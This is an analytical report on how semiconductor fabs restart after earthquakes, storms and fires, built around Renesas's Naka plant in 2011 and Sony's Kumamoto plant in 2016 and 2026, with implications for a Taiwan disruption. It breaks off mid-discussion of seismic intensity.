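# Emergency restoration of chip production after disasters, and what it implies for a Taiwan disruption

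## What must be restored when a chip factory stops

Computer chips are made in fabs, factories that build circuits layer by layer on thin silicon discs called wafers. Earthquakes, fires and power failures have stopped many fabs, and some restarted far sooner than their owners first predicted. The best-known case is the Naka factory of Japanese chipmaker Renesas, which carmakers and other customers helped repair after the 2011 earthquake. Cases like Naka have raised hopes that a crash program could restore chip production after a disruption in Taiwan. Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to CRS's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's research service.

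The speed of past recoveries may show how fast Taiwan's output could return, depending on what has broken and what people mean by a "recovered" factory. Understanding both requires some knowledge of how a fab works.

Chipmakers name their manufacturing processes by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer, more advanced processes. The newest processes in volume production are called the leading edge. According to the OECD, the AI accelerators in data centres are made at 3 to 5 nm. Any fab working at 5 nm or below needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to print the finest patterns, and only ASML makes the machines.

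### The parts of a fab

The building tends to survive. After the April 2024 earthquake in Taiwan, the insurance broker Lockton (2024) found that most fabs resumed work quickly once they finished inspections. But production floors sit at different heights and shake by different amounts. Peak accelerations ranged from 100 to 390 gal (about 0.1 to 0.4 times gravity), and wafers broke even in buildings that survived.

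Filters and air handlers keep dust out of the cleanroom and hold its temperature steady. Steve Frezon describes losing that control in *The process of restarting a semiconductor facility*. He ran the chipmaker NXP's fabs when a winter storm in February 2021 cut electricity, gas and water to its two sites in Austin, Texas. The production machines there, which the industry calls tools, need a temperature within about one degree of the target, and a single particle far thinner than a hair can set off days of troubleshooting. A long stretch without heating did major damage and wrecked air handlers that NXP had expected to last the life of the building. Crews had to cut them out and lift them through the roof by crane, with less than 12 inches to spare.

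The US International Trade Commission (USITC) estimates that a large fab can draw up to 100 megawatts. Frezon wrote that losing power, gas or water for even a fraction of a second forces a fab to pause and fully recheck its equipment and product. NXP's backup generators kept its chemical tanks and safety systems in a safe state, but production still stopped.

Fabs need ultrapure water to rinse wafers repeatedly. USITC estimates that one 30 cm wafer takes about 2,200 gallons (8,300 litres). A fab can also stop if its gases or chemicals run out or are slightly off specification. In 2019 a contaminated batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print patterns, cost TSMC, Taiwan's dominant chipmaker, roughly $550 million of revenue in one quarter (Singal, 2026, *Why chip fabs can't afford to stop*).

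The tools come next. Each of NXP's Austin fabs has just under 1,000 of them, and a wafer goes through the same kinds of tool repeatedly, for cleaning, coating, exposure, etching and inspection, as each layer is added. So a fab with 95% of its tools working may finish no wafers if the other 5% includes every machine for one step.

The wafers on the line, known as work in process, are a separate asset. One of the analysts Singal interviewed said a wafer goes through up to 1,000 steps over several months, and a wafer in the middle of a step when the power fails is often scrap. NXP had to inspect tens of thousands of wafers.

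A modern fab is highly automated, but it still needs staff to do quality checks at various points, and the line halts without them. A one-day labour action at Samsung in April 2026 reportedly cut output on the affected shift by 58% in the business that makes chips to other firms' designs, and by 18% in memory chips.

Fires and earthquakes do not destroy recipes, the exact settings of each tool at each step. But recipes are specific to particular machines, so a replacement tool needs tuning before it works like the old one. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body, estimated in a 2021 article republished by EMSNow that perfecting the process for a chip and increasing its production volume takes around 24 weeks.

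### The order of recovery

Recovery follows a fairly fixed order because most steps depend on the one before. After an earthquake or a fire, engineers first check that the building is safe to enter, then restore power, water and gas. In Texas, the loss of utilities caused the shutdown, so the rest of the recovery had to wait until they returned in late February. NXP then spent several days restoring its safety systems, heating and cooling, and testing the air for stray gases. More staff returned to the cleanrooms on 27 February, twelve days after the shutdown.

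Workers next clean the factory, since there is little point in testing a tool in dirty air. Engineers then work through the tools one by one. NXP needed many days to power up its machines and several more to show that they were fit for production, partly by counting the particles on each one. After an earthquake, engineers also realign tools that the shaking has moved. They then run test wafers, fresh or half-processed, before they risk real ones. Meanwhile, other staff sort the unfinished wafers into those worth finishing and those to throw away.

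The next step is qualification, in which the chipmaker and its customers run tests to confirm that the line produces reliable chips. These tests matter a good deal at a company like NXP, whose chips go into car safety systems. The fab ramps up only after qualification, raising its wafer input (the number of new wafers it starts per day or month) towards the old level, and shipments come last.

In a planned shutdown, when nothing is broken, NXP takes about a week to idle a fab carefully and two more weeks to restart it. After the storm, NXP was still validating the safety of its sites in mid-March, a month after they stopped.

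Newer processes may well take longer to restart. Danish Faruqui, a consultant, told Singal that after a seven-day strike a 28 nm fab might need two weeks to return to high-volume production, and a 3 nm fab four to six weeks. This is one consultant's estimate, not a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, quick restarts at older fabs are too optimistic a guide to how soon AI chip production could recover.

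After a magnitude 7.1 earthquake hit Kumamoto in southern Japan on 28 July 2026, several fabs were at different stages of recovery, according to *日本熊本地震后 当地半导体厂正陆续恢复生产* (2026), a news round-up on the Chinese portal 凤凰网. TSMC had working power and water on 29 July but said that checking and calibrating its tools would take time. Renesas began restarting one plant that evening. At its other plant, it had finished a first safety check of the cleanroom, was still assessing tools and part-made wafers, and planned to restart from 5 August.

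### Three recovery dates

Recovery has three milestones, which can be months apart. Restart is the day a fab starts its first new wafers, full capacity is the day wafer input returns to its old level, and shipment recovery is the day deliveries return to theirs. News reports tend to give a single date for the whole sequence.

The headline of Evertiq's *Sony Semiconductor returns to full operations at Kumamoto facility* (2026) makes a typical mistake by treating a restart as a full recovery. According to the summary beneath it, Sony had begun a staged restart on 4 August and expected to reach its earlier level by mid-August. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026) reports TSMC's announcement that its own Kumamoto fab had fully returned to normal by 4 August. That announcement described only the fab, and a customer whose wafers had broken on 28 July would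 still have had months to wait.

Some recovery figures measure equipment rather than output. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC resumes chip production following biggest earthquake in 25 years* reports that after the April 2024 earthquake, TSMC gave an equipment recovery rate above 70%, with its EUV machines undamaged. This doesn't mean output was at 70%, because each wafer must go through every production step. Production can also lag behind power. After Taiwan's September 1999 earthquake, TSMC had full power again on day 5, but wafer production was at 20% that day and reached 90% on day 8, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest.

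For customers the date that counts is the arrival of chips, and a simple sum gives the earliest one for newly started wafers:

time to first shipment = time to restart + cycle time + assembly and test

Cycle time is the time a wafer takes from its first step to its last. Assembly and test, often done in another factory, means cutting the wafer into chips, packaging them and checking that they work.

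In a hypothetical case, a fab restarts four weeks after an earthquake, its cycle time is twelve weeks, and assembly and test take four. The first new chips ship in week 20. If wafer input takes another eight weeks to return to its old level, the fab reaches full capacity in week 12 and shipments recover in about week 28. A newspaper could reasonably report week 4, week 12 or week 28 as the date of recovery.

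If extra repair crews halve the restart time from four weeks to two, the first shipment moves only from week 20 to week 18. If the repair was expected to take 24 weeks, halving it would bring the first shipment forward from week 40 to week 28. Extra workers shorten the repair but do little to shorten the time a wafer then spends in the fab.

Saving the work in process can matter more than either. In the example, packaging plants keep shipping from the stock they already hold until week 4. If every partly finished wafer is lost, nothing more ships until week 20. If they all survive, the nearly finished ones leave the fab soon after restart and ship in week 8, which cuts the gap in shipments from sixteen weeks to four.

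Inventory also helps, though less than one would expect from company accounts. According to one chipmaker on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated, finished chips that have not yet been packaged can become products in three weeks or less. But most of Renesas's reported inventory has been work in process, and much of that may be inside the fab that has stopped.

Real cycle times are longer than the invented ones, at least for advanced chips. SIA's article gave an average of about 12 weeks, with 14 to 20 for advanced processes, and up to 6 more for assembly and test. An explainer in Semiconductor Engineering gave up to 16–18 weeks in the fab and 8–10 for packaging and testing. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as the typical figure at 2 nm. Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer that plans mass production for 2027, promises 50 days, and 15 for urgent batches.

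Such cuts are conceivable because wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting in queues. A fab can always shorten the wait by making fewer wafers, according to EmbeddedRelated. The first wafers through a restarting, half-empty fab should therefore move faster than usual if enough tools are running, but this advantage fades as the fab fills up.

AI chips also need advanced packaging, which joins processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) to stacks of fast memory, so a restored fab is of little use for AI if the packaging lines are down. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the dies come out of fabrication roughly 16 weeks before shipment and are packaged roughly 8 weeks before. The four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced processor dies in 2025, but more than 90% of the advanced packaging capacity and fast memory. At 2025 volumes, a fairly small part of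 leading-edge wafer output would have covered AI if there had been enough packaging and memory.

### Three classes of disruption

Cycle time and assembly time vary by weeks, but the time to restart can range from days to years, depending mostly on what has happened to the fab.

An interruption, such as a blockade of Taiwan or a long power failure, would stop a fab but leave it intact. Taiwan imports almost 98% of its energy, and CRS warns that this reliance, with limited room for stockpiles, may leave it vulnerable to a blockade. Recovery can begin only once supplies return. Past restarts are a fair guide to what happens after that, but not to when supplies would return.

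Repairable damage can result from an earthquake, as at Naka in 2011, or from limited military strikes. A crash program can help most in this case, because more repair crews and faster delivery of parts can bring the restart forward.

A fab counts as lost if it is destroyed or out of reach. This includes a seized fab, even if its machines are undamaged, because customers abroad can no longer rely on its output. For a lost fab, the time to build a replacement takes the place of the repair time in the sum. A new fab takes 18 to 24 months to build on average, according to SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), and the cycle time is added to that.

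A disruption can move from one class to the next. The Texas storm began as an interruption, with a loss of utilities, and ended with damaged tools and a hole in the roof. A blockade that left Taiwan's fabs short of power for months might also damage them, through heat and damp instead of cold. A war could also leave one fab short of electricity and another in ruins, so no single recovery time would apply to the whole island.

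## The Renesas Naka factory after the 2011 earthquake

Naka is a good case to study closely because many of the people involved recorded what happened and when. Renesas published its repair schedule each time it changed, its managers gave interviews, three Japanese academics reconstructed the events, and a Toyota production expert who helped lead the repair described it to a journalist. They agree that outsiders got the factory running sooner than Renesas had expected, but they disagree about how much sooner and about when the factory was back to normal.

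### The factory

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 stopped five of Renesas's fabs and three of its assembly and test sites. Two weeks later, Renesas reported that seven of the eight were restarting and that only the Naka factory was still shut because of earthquake damage. Naka is in Hitachinaka, about 70 miles (110 km) north-east of Tokyo.

Naka had two production lines in separate buildings, according to *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015). The older line used 200 mm wafers and 90–130 nm processes to make microcontrollers for cars. A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip that runs one device, such as a fuel injection system, and Matsuo counted 50 or more of them in a typical car. The newer line, which a fire damaged in 2021, made mobile phone chips on 300 mm wafers at 40 nm and above, so both lines were far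 behind today's leading edge.

Naka mattered much more to carmakers than its size would suggest. The whole site made up only 15% of Renesas's production capacity, but in 2010 its 200 mm line alone supplied about 20% of the world market for car microcontrollers, out of Renesas's total share of 44%.

### What the earthquake broke

The earthquake severely damaged a nearby electrical substation, so the first inspectors worked by torchlight. Ali Sebt, chief operating officer of Renesas's American arm, recalled this in *Renesas: Rebuilt and revitalized* (2011), an interview with the trade magazine Solid State Technology. The first messages from the site left it unclear whether the factory could be saved.

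The lights came back on in the 300 mm cleanroom on 20 March and in the 200 mm cleanroom on 24 March, according to an open letter of 28 March from Renesas's president, Yasushi Akao (Akao, in *Renesas updates on Japanese manufacturing*). Akao wrote that the building was safe, although parts of the ceilings, walls and wiring had failed. Inspectors had found no large misalignment of the machines, but many machines had internal damage.

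Other accounts are grimmer. Matsuo wrote that walls and ceilings had collapsed, that people could walk into the cleanrooms in street shoes, and that the earthquake had partly or completely destroyed hundreds of precision machines. In The Truth About Cars' *An Unsung Hero Recalls How A Worldwide Crisis Was Averted*, the Toyota expert, who is not named, remembered a jumble of displaced equipment, pipes leaking concentrated acid, dangerous high-voltage lines and an aftershock every two hours.

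Akao was writing to customers he wanted to keep, and his engineers had only just begun to diagnose the machines. The Toyota expert was describing a rescue, which sounds more impressive if the damage was worse. Renesas's financial accounts provide a check on both descriptions. Sasaki's *Disaster Management and JIT of Automobile Supply Chain* reproduces the company's breakdown of its losses, which included ¥43.1 billion to repair buildings and equipment but only ¥6.2 billion for buildings and equipment it had to scrap. Renesas also wrote off ¥7.3 billion of inventory. The total came to ¥65.5 billion before insurance, about 85% of it at Naka, according to *ものづくり立国日本の再興と現下の課題*, Saeki's 2011 study of how Japan's car industry coped with the earthquake.

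Renesas therefore spent about seven times as much on repairs as it lost on scrapped assets. This ratio probably overstates slightly how much was repairable, because companies write off old machines at their depreciated value, which may be far below the price of new ones. Even so, the figures suggest that the damage, though severe, left most of Naka's equipment repairable.

### How the forecast shrank

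Renesas changed its forecast for Naka's recovery at least four times, so the common claim that the factory came back three months early depends on which forecast one starts from.

| Date of forecast | Start of new wafers | Supply back to its old level |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 1 September (Matsuo) or 1 August (Sasaki) | No date |
| 28 March | July, for part of the factory | No date |
| 22 April | 15 June (200 mm), July (300 mm) | No date |
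| 11 May | 1 June (200 mm), 6 June (300 mm) | End of October |
| 10 June | Both lines had restarted, on 1 and 6 June | End of September |

The April dates come from Renesas's release of 22 April and the May dates from Evertiq's *Renesas: Naka aims for pre-earthquake capacity in October* (2011). Renesas confirmed in a release of 10 June that both lines had restarted on schedule. The supply dates in the last column are based on the combined output of Naka and other fabs.

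The repair was finished three months before Matsuo's September date, two months before Sasaki's August date, and about one month before the July target that Renesas announced publicly. Matsuo and Sasaki both date the first forecast they report to 21 March, and neither explains the difference. Matsuo's date is perhaps better supported, because he cited a Renesas document and interviewed two of the company's senior managers in July 2011.

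The largest single improvement in the target date, from September (or August) to July, came in the week before 28 March. The crews could not have repaired much by then, because Renesas was only about to start testing the power supply for its production machines. But the lights had come on in the second cleanroom on 24 March, Akao had inspected the site himself, and Renesas explained its July target by saying it now knew for sure that the cleanroom and production facilities were usable. So some of the three months, possibly more than half, may be the correction of a forecast that engineers had made before they could see the plant's condition clearly.

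The Toyota expert's recollections suggest otherwise. He said that on 1 April, when the July target was already public, Renesas told the helpers that basic repairs would take two and a half months and that mass production would start in September. The company's engineers may have been more pessimistic than its president, or they may have been talking about different things, since the July target covered only part of the factory. If the expert is right, the crews deserve credit for nearly the whole three months.

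Later revisions are easier to attribute to the crash program, because by then people had seen the damage and were repairing it. Between 28 March and 11 May, Renesas moved the expected restart of the 200 mm line from July to 15 June and then to 1 June, and that of the 300 mm line from July to 6 June. It credited outside helpers for both changes. On the most cautious reading, the crash program saved about a month.

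### How the crews saved time

The helpers at Naka did as much of the work as they could in parallel instead of following the usual sequence. *Renesas, Naka, Earthquake, Fab Image gallery* (2011), a text accompanying photographs of the repair, describes a thousand different tasks going on at once, with people working in shifts around the clock.

According to the Toyota expert, the Renesas engineers estimated that basic repairs would take two and a half months. He told them he would not listen to estimates and that they would finish in ten days. Crews restored the power lines within three days, although aftershocks forced them to do some of the work twice.

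Workers disconnected the factory's 150 specialised chemical pumps and sent them back to their manufacturers, which returned them rebuilt ten days later. The manufacturers had the right workshops and parts, and the crews at Naka could do other work in the meantime.

About 1,700 pieces of equipment needed repair, reinstallation or alignment. Many were imported, and the foreign technicians who maintained them had gone home. Japan's trade ministry helped to track them down, according to the Toyota expert. This is the clearest case of government help in the repair, but it rests on one anonymous recollection, which includes neither the number of technicians nor the names of their employers.

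Spare parts were another bottleneck. Renesas borrowed some from factories in the United States and elsewhere. Some of its suppliers' other customers also agreed to wait longer for parts such as gas indicators so that Naka could have them first. Such favours can save weeks when a part has a long waiting list, but they depend on other factories being able to spare it.

Team leaders met twice a day in a large room that served as a crisis centre. Their rule was to report only problems and ask for ideas. With a thousand tasks under way, ordinary progress reports could have taken all day.

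Design News' *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery* (2011) reports that the site was hard to reach because trains had stopped and petrol was unavailable. Even delivering a machine was difficult. Some suppliers and customers who were at the plant could not get home, so they stayed in company dormitories, at times without running water, and helped with the restoration. Employees shared cars, and some bought bicycles for commutes of more than four hours.

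Crews began testing before all the repairs were finished. They ran the first test wafers on the 200 mm line on 23 April and on the 300 mm line on 25 April. More than two weeks later, Renesas had still not quite finished repairing the 300 mm equipment. By 10 June, it had reported that the test wafers matched the quality and reliability of those made before the earthquake.

### How many people came, and who sent them

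A Renesas executive told The Detroit Bureau that as many as 2,500 people were working in the factory at any one time, compared with the usual few hundred. Matsuo gave a peak of just over 2,500 outside helpers per day. Saeki's figure is 25,000, but this looks like a tenfold error, because no other account comes close and so many people probably wouldn't have fitted inside.

The often-cited total of 80,000 people may well be a count of working days, with a person who came for thirty days counted thirty times. The total would reach 80,000 with 2,500 people working for 32 days, or with about 1,000 people a day over the 82 days before the restart. But Renesas's executives described it as a number of people and included teams working on equipment elsewhere, so it is unclear which the figure measures. The peak of 2,500 people is more useful for planning a similar effort.

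The Toyota expert named Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Canon among the firms that sent people. Saeki listed the main types of firm that helped: builders of industrial plants, general contractors, and makers of electrical goods and car parts, including Denso, Toyota's largest supplier. Competing chipmakers also helped. They had a reason to, since a car contains chips from several companies, and a carmaker that cannot get one chip stops buying the others.

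Carmakers knew little about making chips, but Renesas needed their skill at organising repairs. In 2007 an earthquake had stopped a factory of Riken, which made half of Japan's piston rings. Car and parts makers had 700 skilled people on site within three days, and Riken restarted production of its main products a week after the earthquake. So by 2011 the carmakers had a practised routine for repairing a supplier's factory, and managers who were used to directing other companies' staff.

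Toyota also had a method for deciding where to send engineers. According to Saeki, it took about a week to list 500 parts that would be hard to obtain. It then sorted them by whether suppliers could not restore production, could restore it but did not know when, or had a firm date. Toyota sent engineers to whichever supplier was delaying all the others, and repeated the exercise once that problem was solved. Because it could compare suppliers, which a chipmaker on its own could not, Toyota could identify Renesas as the worst case among 659 suppliers in serious trouble and send people there.

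Carmakers can supply electricians and project managers and apply pressure, but specialized chipmaking skills, such as aligning a lithography machine, still had to come from Renesas and the machine makers. This is presumably why a ministry got involved when foreign technicians were missing.

Many companies did this without being paid. Saeki's later paper, *東日本大震災からの復興* (2012), attributes this to trust between Japanese firms that have traded with one another for decades and will accept a loss now because they expect the relationship to make up for it. That may be so, but self-interest also explains a lot. Toyota estimated that the earthquake cut its operating profit by about ¥110 billion in the financial year that ended on 31 March, less than three weeks after it struck. This was already much more than Renesas's entire loss. Not all of it was due to chips, but a company losing money at that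 rate had good reason to lend out a few hundred engineers.

### When was the factory back to normal?

The Toyota expert's account sounds much faster than the official one, but most of the conflict disappears when each claim is matched to the right date. He said the basic repairs took ten days, the machines were running by the end of April, and full production returned in August, six months ahead of the original estimate. Renesas restarted mass production in June and expected full supply at the end of September.

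The Truth About Cars and Solid State Technology both published photographs of the tidied cleanroom that they dated to 11 April, ten days after 1 April. Sebt told Design News that the equipment was back in place within 20 days. If the photographs show when the work was done, those 20 days cannot have started at the earthquake, but they could have started around 23 March, when the lights were coming back on. The "basic repairs" therefore probably meant restoring the power, pipes and walls and putting the machines back in position. They cannot have included all the work on the machines themselves, which was still unfinished in May.

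The machines that were "running" at the end of April were making test wafers. Renesas's dates of 23 and 25 April match this closely.

Full production in August is harder to confirm. In May, Renesas forecast that wafer input would return to its old level by the end of July, which is close to the expert's date. But Renesas mentioned capacity added at other fabs just before giving the July date, so it is unclear whether it expected Naka to reach that level on its own. Sebt later said that Naka reached 90% of its original capacity in September. If he meant finished chips, the two claims are compatible, since chips leaving the factory in September came from wafers started a couple of months earlier. If he meant wafer input, the expert's date was at least a month too early, and Naka was still 10% below its original capacity in September. Sebt's figure is safer to use because he was speaking only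 weeks later, for the company that had the data.

Saeki judged in 2012 that supply had recovered by about the end of September, while Sasaki put the recovery in mid-September. By then Renesas had moved some of its products to other fabs, so the recovery in supply does not show that Naka itself was back to normal. Matsuo reported that Renesas expected these fabs to provide half of Naka's old capacity by October. If they did, supply could have recovered with Naka running at half its old capacity.

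The claim of "six months earlier" seems to compare full production with first deliveries. The expert said that a September restart would have meant first deliveries in January. Full production in August is five months before that. Comparing restart dates gives the familiar three months, for a June restart instead of a September one.

None of the main witnesses was disinterested. The expert was describing his own achievement from memory. Renesas wanted to keep its customers, but they could check its published forecasts against events, and it met its June dates exactly. Matsuo had advised Renesas's predecessors for ten years, and he acknowledged that his study covers the chipmaker's side better than Toyota's. The restart dates of 1 and 6 June are still reliable, because no account contradicts them and Renesas announced them within days.

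Renesas planned to start delivering chips from the restarted lines at the end of August, 173 days after the earthquake. That is 82 days to restart the 200 mm line and 91 to make and deliver chips on it. Matsuo put the first deliveries at 1 August, but he seems to have added a standard two months to the restart date. By either count, a large part of the wait came after the repair crews had finished.

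### What the remaining delay cost

Toyota's own plants suffered only minor damage, according to its *Establishment of Companywide Countermeasures Headquarters and Emergency Response Measures in Disaster Regions*. Because it could not get parts, Toyota still closed all its plants in Japan for two weeks and reopened them at about half speed in April. Matsuo reports how far each carmaker's domestic output fell from the same month of 2010.

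| 2011 | Toyota | Nissan | Honda | All Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | −62.7% | −52.4% | −62.9% | −57.3% |
| April | −78.4% | −48.7% | −81.0% | −60.1% |
| May | −54.4% | +0.8% | −53.4% | −30.9% |
| June | −15.9% | +1.9% | −50.6% | −13.9% |
| July | −12.5% | +15.3% | −18.5% | −8.9% |
| August | +11.9% | −2.5% | −17.2% | +1.8% |

In April, Toyota made about 54,000 vehicles in Japan, compared with 249,000 a year earlier. Carmakers across the country built roughly 980,000 fewer vehicles in March and April than in the same months of 2010.

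The New York Times, quoted in EEJournal's *Renesas in Japan scrambles to restart*, called the lack of chips from the Naka plant "a big reason" why Japanese car production had halved. Matsuo also treats Naka as central to Toyota's three-month recovery. Honda was especially exposed. Sasaki reported that about 80% of its cars used Renesas microcontrollers, and that it had let its chip stocks run down and had only just ordered more when the earthquake struck.

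However, a chip shortage alone does not explain the timing of the fall and recovery in car production. Akao wrote in March that Renesas could meet about 70% of Naka's orders until the end of May from finished chips and chips already in assembly. Car production was lowest in April, when those chips were still available and Toyota was also short of about 150 kinds of part. According to Saeki, the stock ran out at the end of May. Chip supply should therefore have been tightest from June to August, but car output recovered in those months. Nissan's output was back to its 2010 level in May, before Naka had started any new wafers for sale.

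The cars built that summer must have relied mostly on chips made before the earthquake or at other fabs. Luck played a large part, because Renesas had built up unusually large stocks in the preceding quarters for unrelated reasons. Sebt admitted that an earthquake during a chip shortage "would have been disastrous". The company also offered customers more capable microcontrollers in place of the ones it could not deliver.

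The repair may have helped the car industry before it yielded any chips. On 22 April, Toyota said that its production would return to normal in November or December. On 11 May, the day Renesas brought forward its restart dates, Toyota announced that output would recover in June. Matsuo wrote that Toyota did this once it had a reasonable prospect of getting enough parts. A carmaker that does not know when the next chips will arrive has to ration the ones it has, but it can use them up once it has a date it trusts. This would explain how a factory that shipped no newly made chips until August could help car output in June, though nobody has shown that it is why Toyota sped up, and Toyota was solving many other shortages at the time.

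### Why so many carmakers depended on one plant

Toyota had tried to avoid this kind of dependence. It cut Denso's share of its purchases of fuel injection and similar control systems from 74% in 1992 to 44% by 2007. After the earthquake, it turned out that all of Toyota's direct suppliers were buying the same microcontrollers from Naka. Honda's three electronics suppliers also relied on Naka. Sasaki compares the supply chain to a diamond that widens from the carmaker to its suppliers, then narrows to a few specialised companies further down. Toyota did not generally track suppliers beyond the second tier, so the narrow point was easy to miss.

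Matsuo suspects that people noticed the problem but found it too hard to fix. Car chips have to meet much stricter standards than phone chips. According to a Denso manager's comparison, which Matsuo reproduces, the acceptable defect rate is about one per million chips in cars and about 200 per million in consumer goods. A car chip should also last 20 years and survive temperatures from −40 °C to at least 175 °C. Few companies could meet such standards at a low price, and the foundries (companies that make chips to other firms' designs) did not make car microcontrollers.

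Software also made it hard for customers to switch suppliers. Each buyer writes its own code for the microcontroller, and a single car contained five to ten million lines of it. Even if a company rewrote the code for a rival's chip, the new chip might respond slightly faster or slower, so engineers would have to readjust the whole system to keep the car safe. Companies were reluctant to pay for all this twice as insurance against a disaster that might never come.

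Renesas had difficulty making the same chip in two of its own fabs, even when the wafer size and line width were the same, because the fabs had come from three companies, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC, that had each developed their own processes. Renesas also had 100,000 different products and had lost money for three years running. According to a Japanese government case note on the company (2015), it was already working on second production sites before the earthquake, and customers pressed it to go faster afterwards.

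### Did customers slow the repair down?

Buyers of car microcontrollers usually certify the production line, and after that the chipmaker cannot easily change its equipment or recipes. Matsuo cites Yunokami's claim that this practice may have prolonged the Naka factory's recovery.

The mechanism is plausible because a repair crew in a hurry will use whatever pump or machine it can find, and on a certified line each substitution might raise doubt about whether the line is still the one customers approved. In some cases the new or reconditioned equipment at Naka improved yields, the share of chips that work, but even an improvement is a change that somebody has to check.

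If Yunokami is right, certification probably delayed Naka by weeks rather than many months, though the schedule gives only a rough limit. About six weeks passed between the first test wafers and mass production on each line, and certification can account for only part of that, since engineers were also still repairing machines. After the restart, Renesas allowed three months until the first deliveries, while Saeki put the normal time from bare wafer to finished chip at about two months. The extra month might include customers' checks, or the slowness of a line starting up.

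The checks also had some value, since faults are to be expected in a newly rebuilt fab. Certification probably did more harm by making it hard to use another fab in the meantime. The Toyota expert thought moving Naka's production elsewhere would have taken nearly a year, which helps explain why everyone concentrated on repairing Naka.

### What can one rescue prove?

The Naka factory was making new wafers again less than three months after the earthquake collapsed ceilings and damaged hundreds of machines. Earthquake damage of this kind therefore does not necessarily stop a fab for half a year or more.

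It is much weaker evidence for how much the extra people achieved, because nobody knows what Renesas would have managed alone. The early forecasts are a poor guide to that, for the reasons given above. Comparing Naka with Renesas's other damaged fabs, which restarted within about a month and received far less attention, does not help much either. The 2,500 helpers went to Naka because it was the worst hit, so its slower restart does not show that they delayed it.

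The Naka example is also subject to selection bias. People remember and write about it because the repair went well, and those involved in an equally energetic repair that failed would probably have given fewer interviews. We cannot tell from one case how often such efforts work.

The Naka case also doesn't show how much of the recovery was due to the methods used and how much to favorable circumstances. The building was still standing, other factories had spare parts to lend, the foreign technicians could come back, and Renesas happened to have large stocks. Most importantly, dozens of companies agreed that this factory was their most urgent problem. If the earthquake had wrecked five factories like Naka, each might have received a fifth of the electricians, and the pump makers would have had 750 pumps to repair instead of 150.

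## Factories struck by earthquakes more than once

Several fabs have now been through a strong earthquake twice. Since the 2011 earthquake can't be rerun with fewer helpers at Naka, these repeats are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the site and the ground under it stay the same while the owner's preparations change. The comparison is loose, because no two earthquakes shake a building alike and the owner also replaces machines and staff over the years.

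The best comparison comes from Kumamoto, in southern Japan, where earthquakes stopped the same chip plants in April 2016 and July 2026. Sony's plant recovered several times faster the second time, which the company attributes partly to ten years of preparation.

### Sony's image-sensor plant in 2016 and 2026

Sony's plant in Kikuyo, a town just north-east of Kumamoto city, makes image sensors, the chips that turn light into a digital picture. In 2016 it was Sony's main source of sensors for digital cameras and security cameras. Two large earthquakes, on 14 and 16 April that year, shut it down.

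According to Sony's damage survey, which Evertiq's *Sony* (2016) summarises, the worst damage was on the upper floors, where Sony assembled and measured chips. The shaking had damaged both the cleanrooms and the machines there. The wafer cleanrooms, on the lower floors, had no significant damage. Most of the finished chips had survived, and Sony was already shipping them.

Sony's wafer cleanrooms came through the 16 April earthquake more or less intact, but they were due to restart last. Sony had testing running again upstairs by 9 May and planned to restart assembly from 17 May and wafer processing from 21 May, five weeks after the earthquake, according to the company statement in Image Sensors World's *Sony Kumamoto TEC Status, 4th Update* (2016). Perhaps Sony did not want to run a clean process underneath the reinforcement work on the upper floors, or it may take longer to check a whole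 wafer line than a set of test machines.

The date of full recovery is less certain. Jiji Press' *Chip Plants in Quake-Hit Kumamoto Restarting Operations* gives three and a half months, which implies the end of July 2016. Reuters' *Sony Says Earthquake Damage Will Cost it $1 Billion in Profits* (2016) reported on 24 May that wafer production would "resume" by the end of August, three months later than Sony's planned restart. If Reuters meant a return to full wafer production, the two dates are consistent, and Sony recovered about a month earlier than it had forecast.

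The magnitude 7.1 earthquake of 28 July 2026 cut power to thousands of homes and stopped trains, according to Reuters' *Major earthquake hits Japan's Kyushu region* (2026). Sony halted the Kikuyo plant at once. The day after the staged restart began, Jiji Press reported that full recovery could take a month from the earthquake, a little later than Sony's mid-August target.

| Sony's Kikuyo plant | 2016 | 2026 |
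|---|---|---|
| Restart of wafer processing | 21 May (planned), 35 days after the 16 April earthquake | From 4 August (staged restart of the plant), after 7 days |
| Return to old output | After about three and a half months | Expected by mid-August, after about 18 days |
| Sony's estimate of the cost | ¥115 billion (May 2016) | About ¥16 billion (November 2026) |

Sony confirmed in November that the plant had recovered, according to AlphaSense's summary of the company's results, *SONY GROUP CORPORATION Earnings*. The ¥16 billion consists mainly of damaged work in process, repairs and downtime.

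The 2016 cost estimate is seven times as high, but the two estimates measure different things. Sony forecast the ¥115 billion in lost profit while most of the plant was still idle, and ¥105 billion of it was for image sensors and digital cameras combined. The forecast therefore seems to include lost profit on cameras that Sony could not sell because it lacked sensors. The earthquake also hurt other camera makers (Digital Camera World, *A 2016 earthquake delayed cameras for months*, 2026).

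The cost relative to the size of the business is perhaps more informative. In 2016 Sony forecast a ¥40 billion annual loss for the division that made its sensors, although ¥30 billion of that was for cancelled camera modules. In its *Q2 FY2026 Consolidated Financial Results* (2026), Sony forecast a ¥450 billion profit for its sensor business, ¥30 billion more than it had expected in July. The later earthquake cost the business less than 4% of a year's profit.

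### How hard did the plant shake?

Before crediting preparation, one has to know whether the plant was shaken equally hard both times. Magnitude describes the energy released at the earthquake's source, so it can't settle this. Japan's weather agency also publishes the intensity of shaking at each place, on a ten-step scale from 0 to 7, with 5 and 6 each split into a lower and an upper half.

In 2026 the shaking reached intensity 7 in Uki and Hikawa, south of Kumamoto city, but only 5-upper in Kikuyo (Chen 2026, *Magnitude 7.1 quake strikes Japan's Kumamoto*). On Sony's July 2026 results call, an Asahi Shimbun reporter asked whether there was less damage than in 2016 because the shaking in Kikuyo had been slightly weaker and because Sony had strengthened the plant. A company representative agreed with both explanations (Statementdog, *索尼 (SONY) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*).

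"Slightly weaker" can conceal a lot, because the scale is logarithmic. The agency calculates intensity from a filtered record of the ground's acceleration:

I = 2 log₁₀(a) + 0.94

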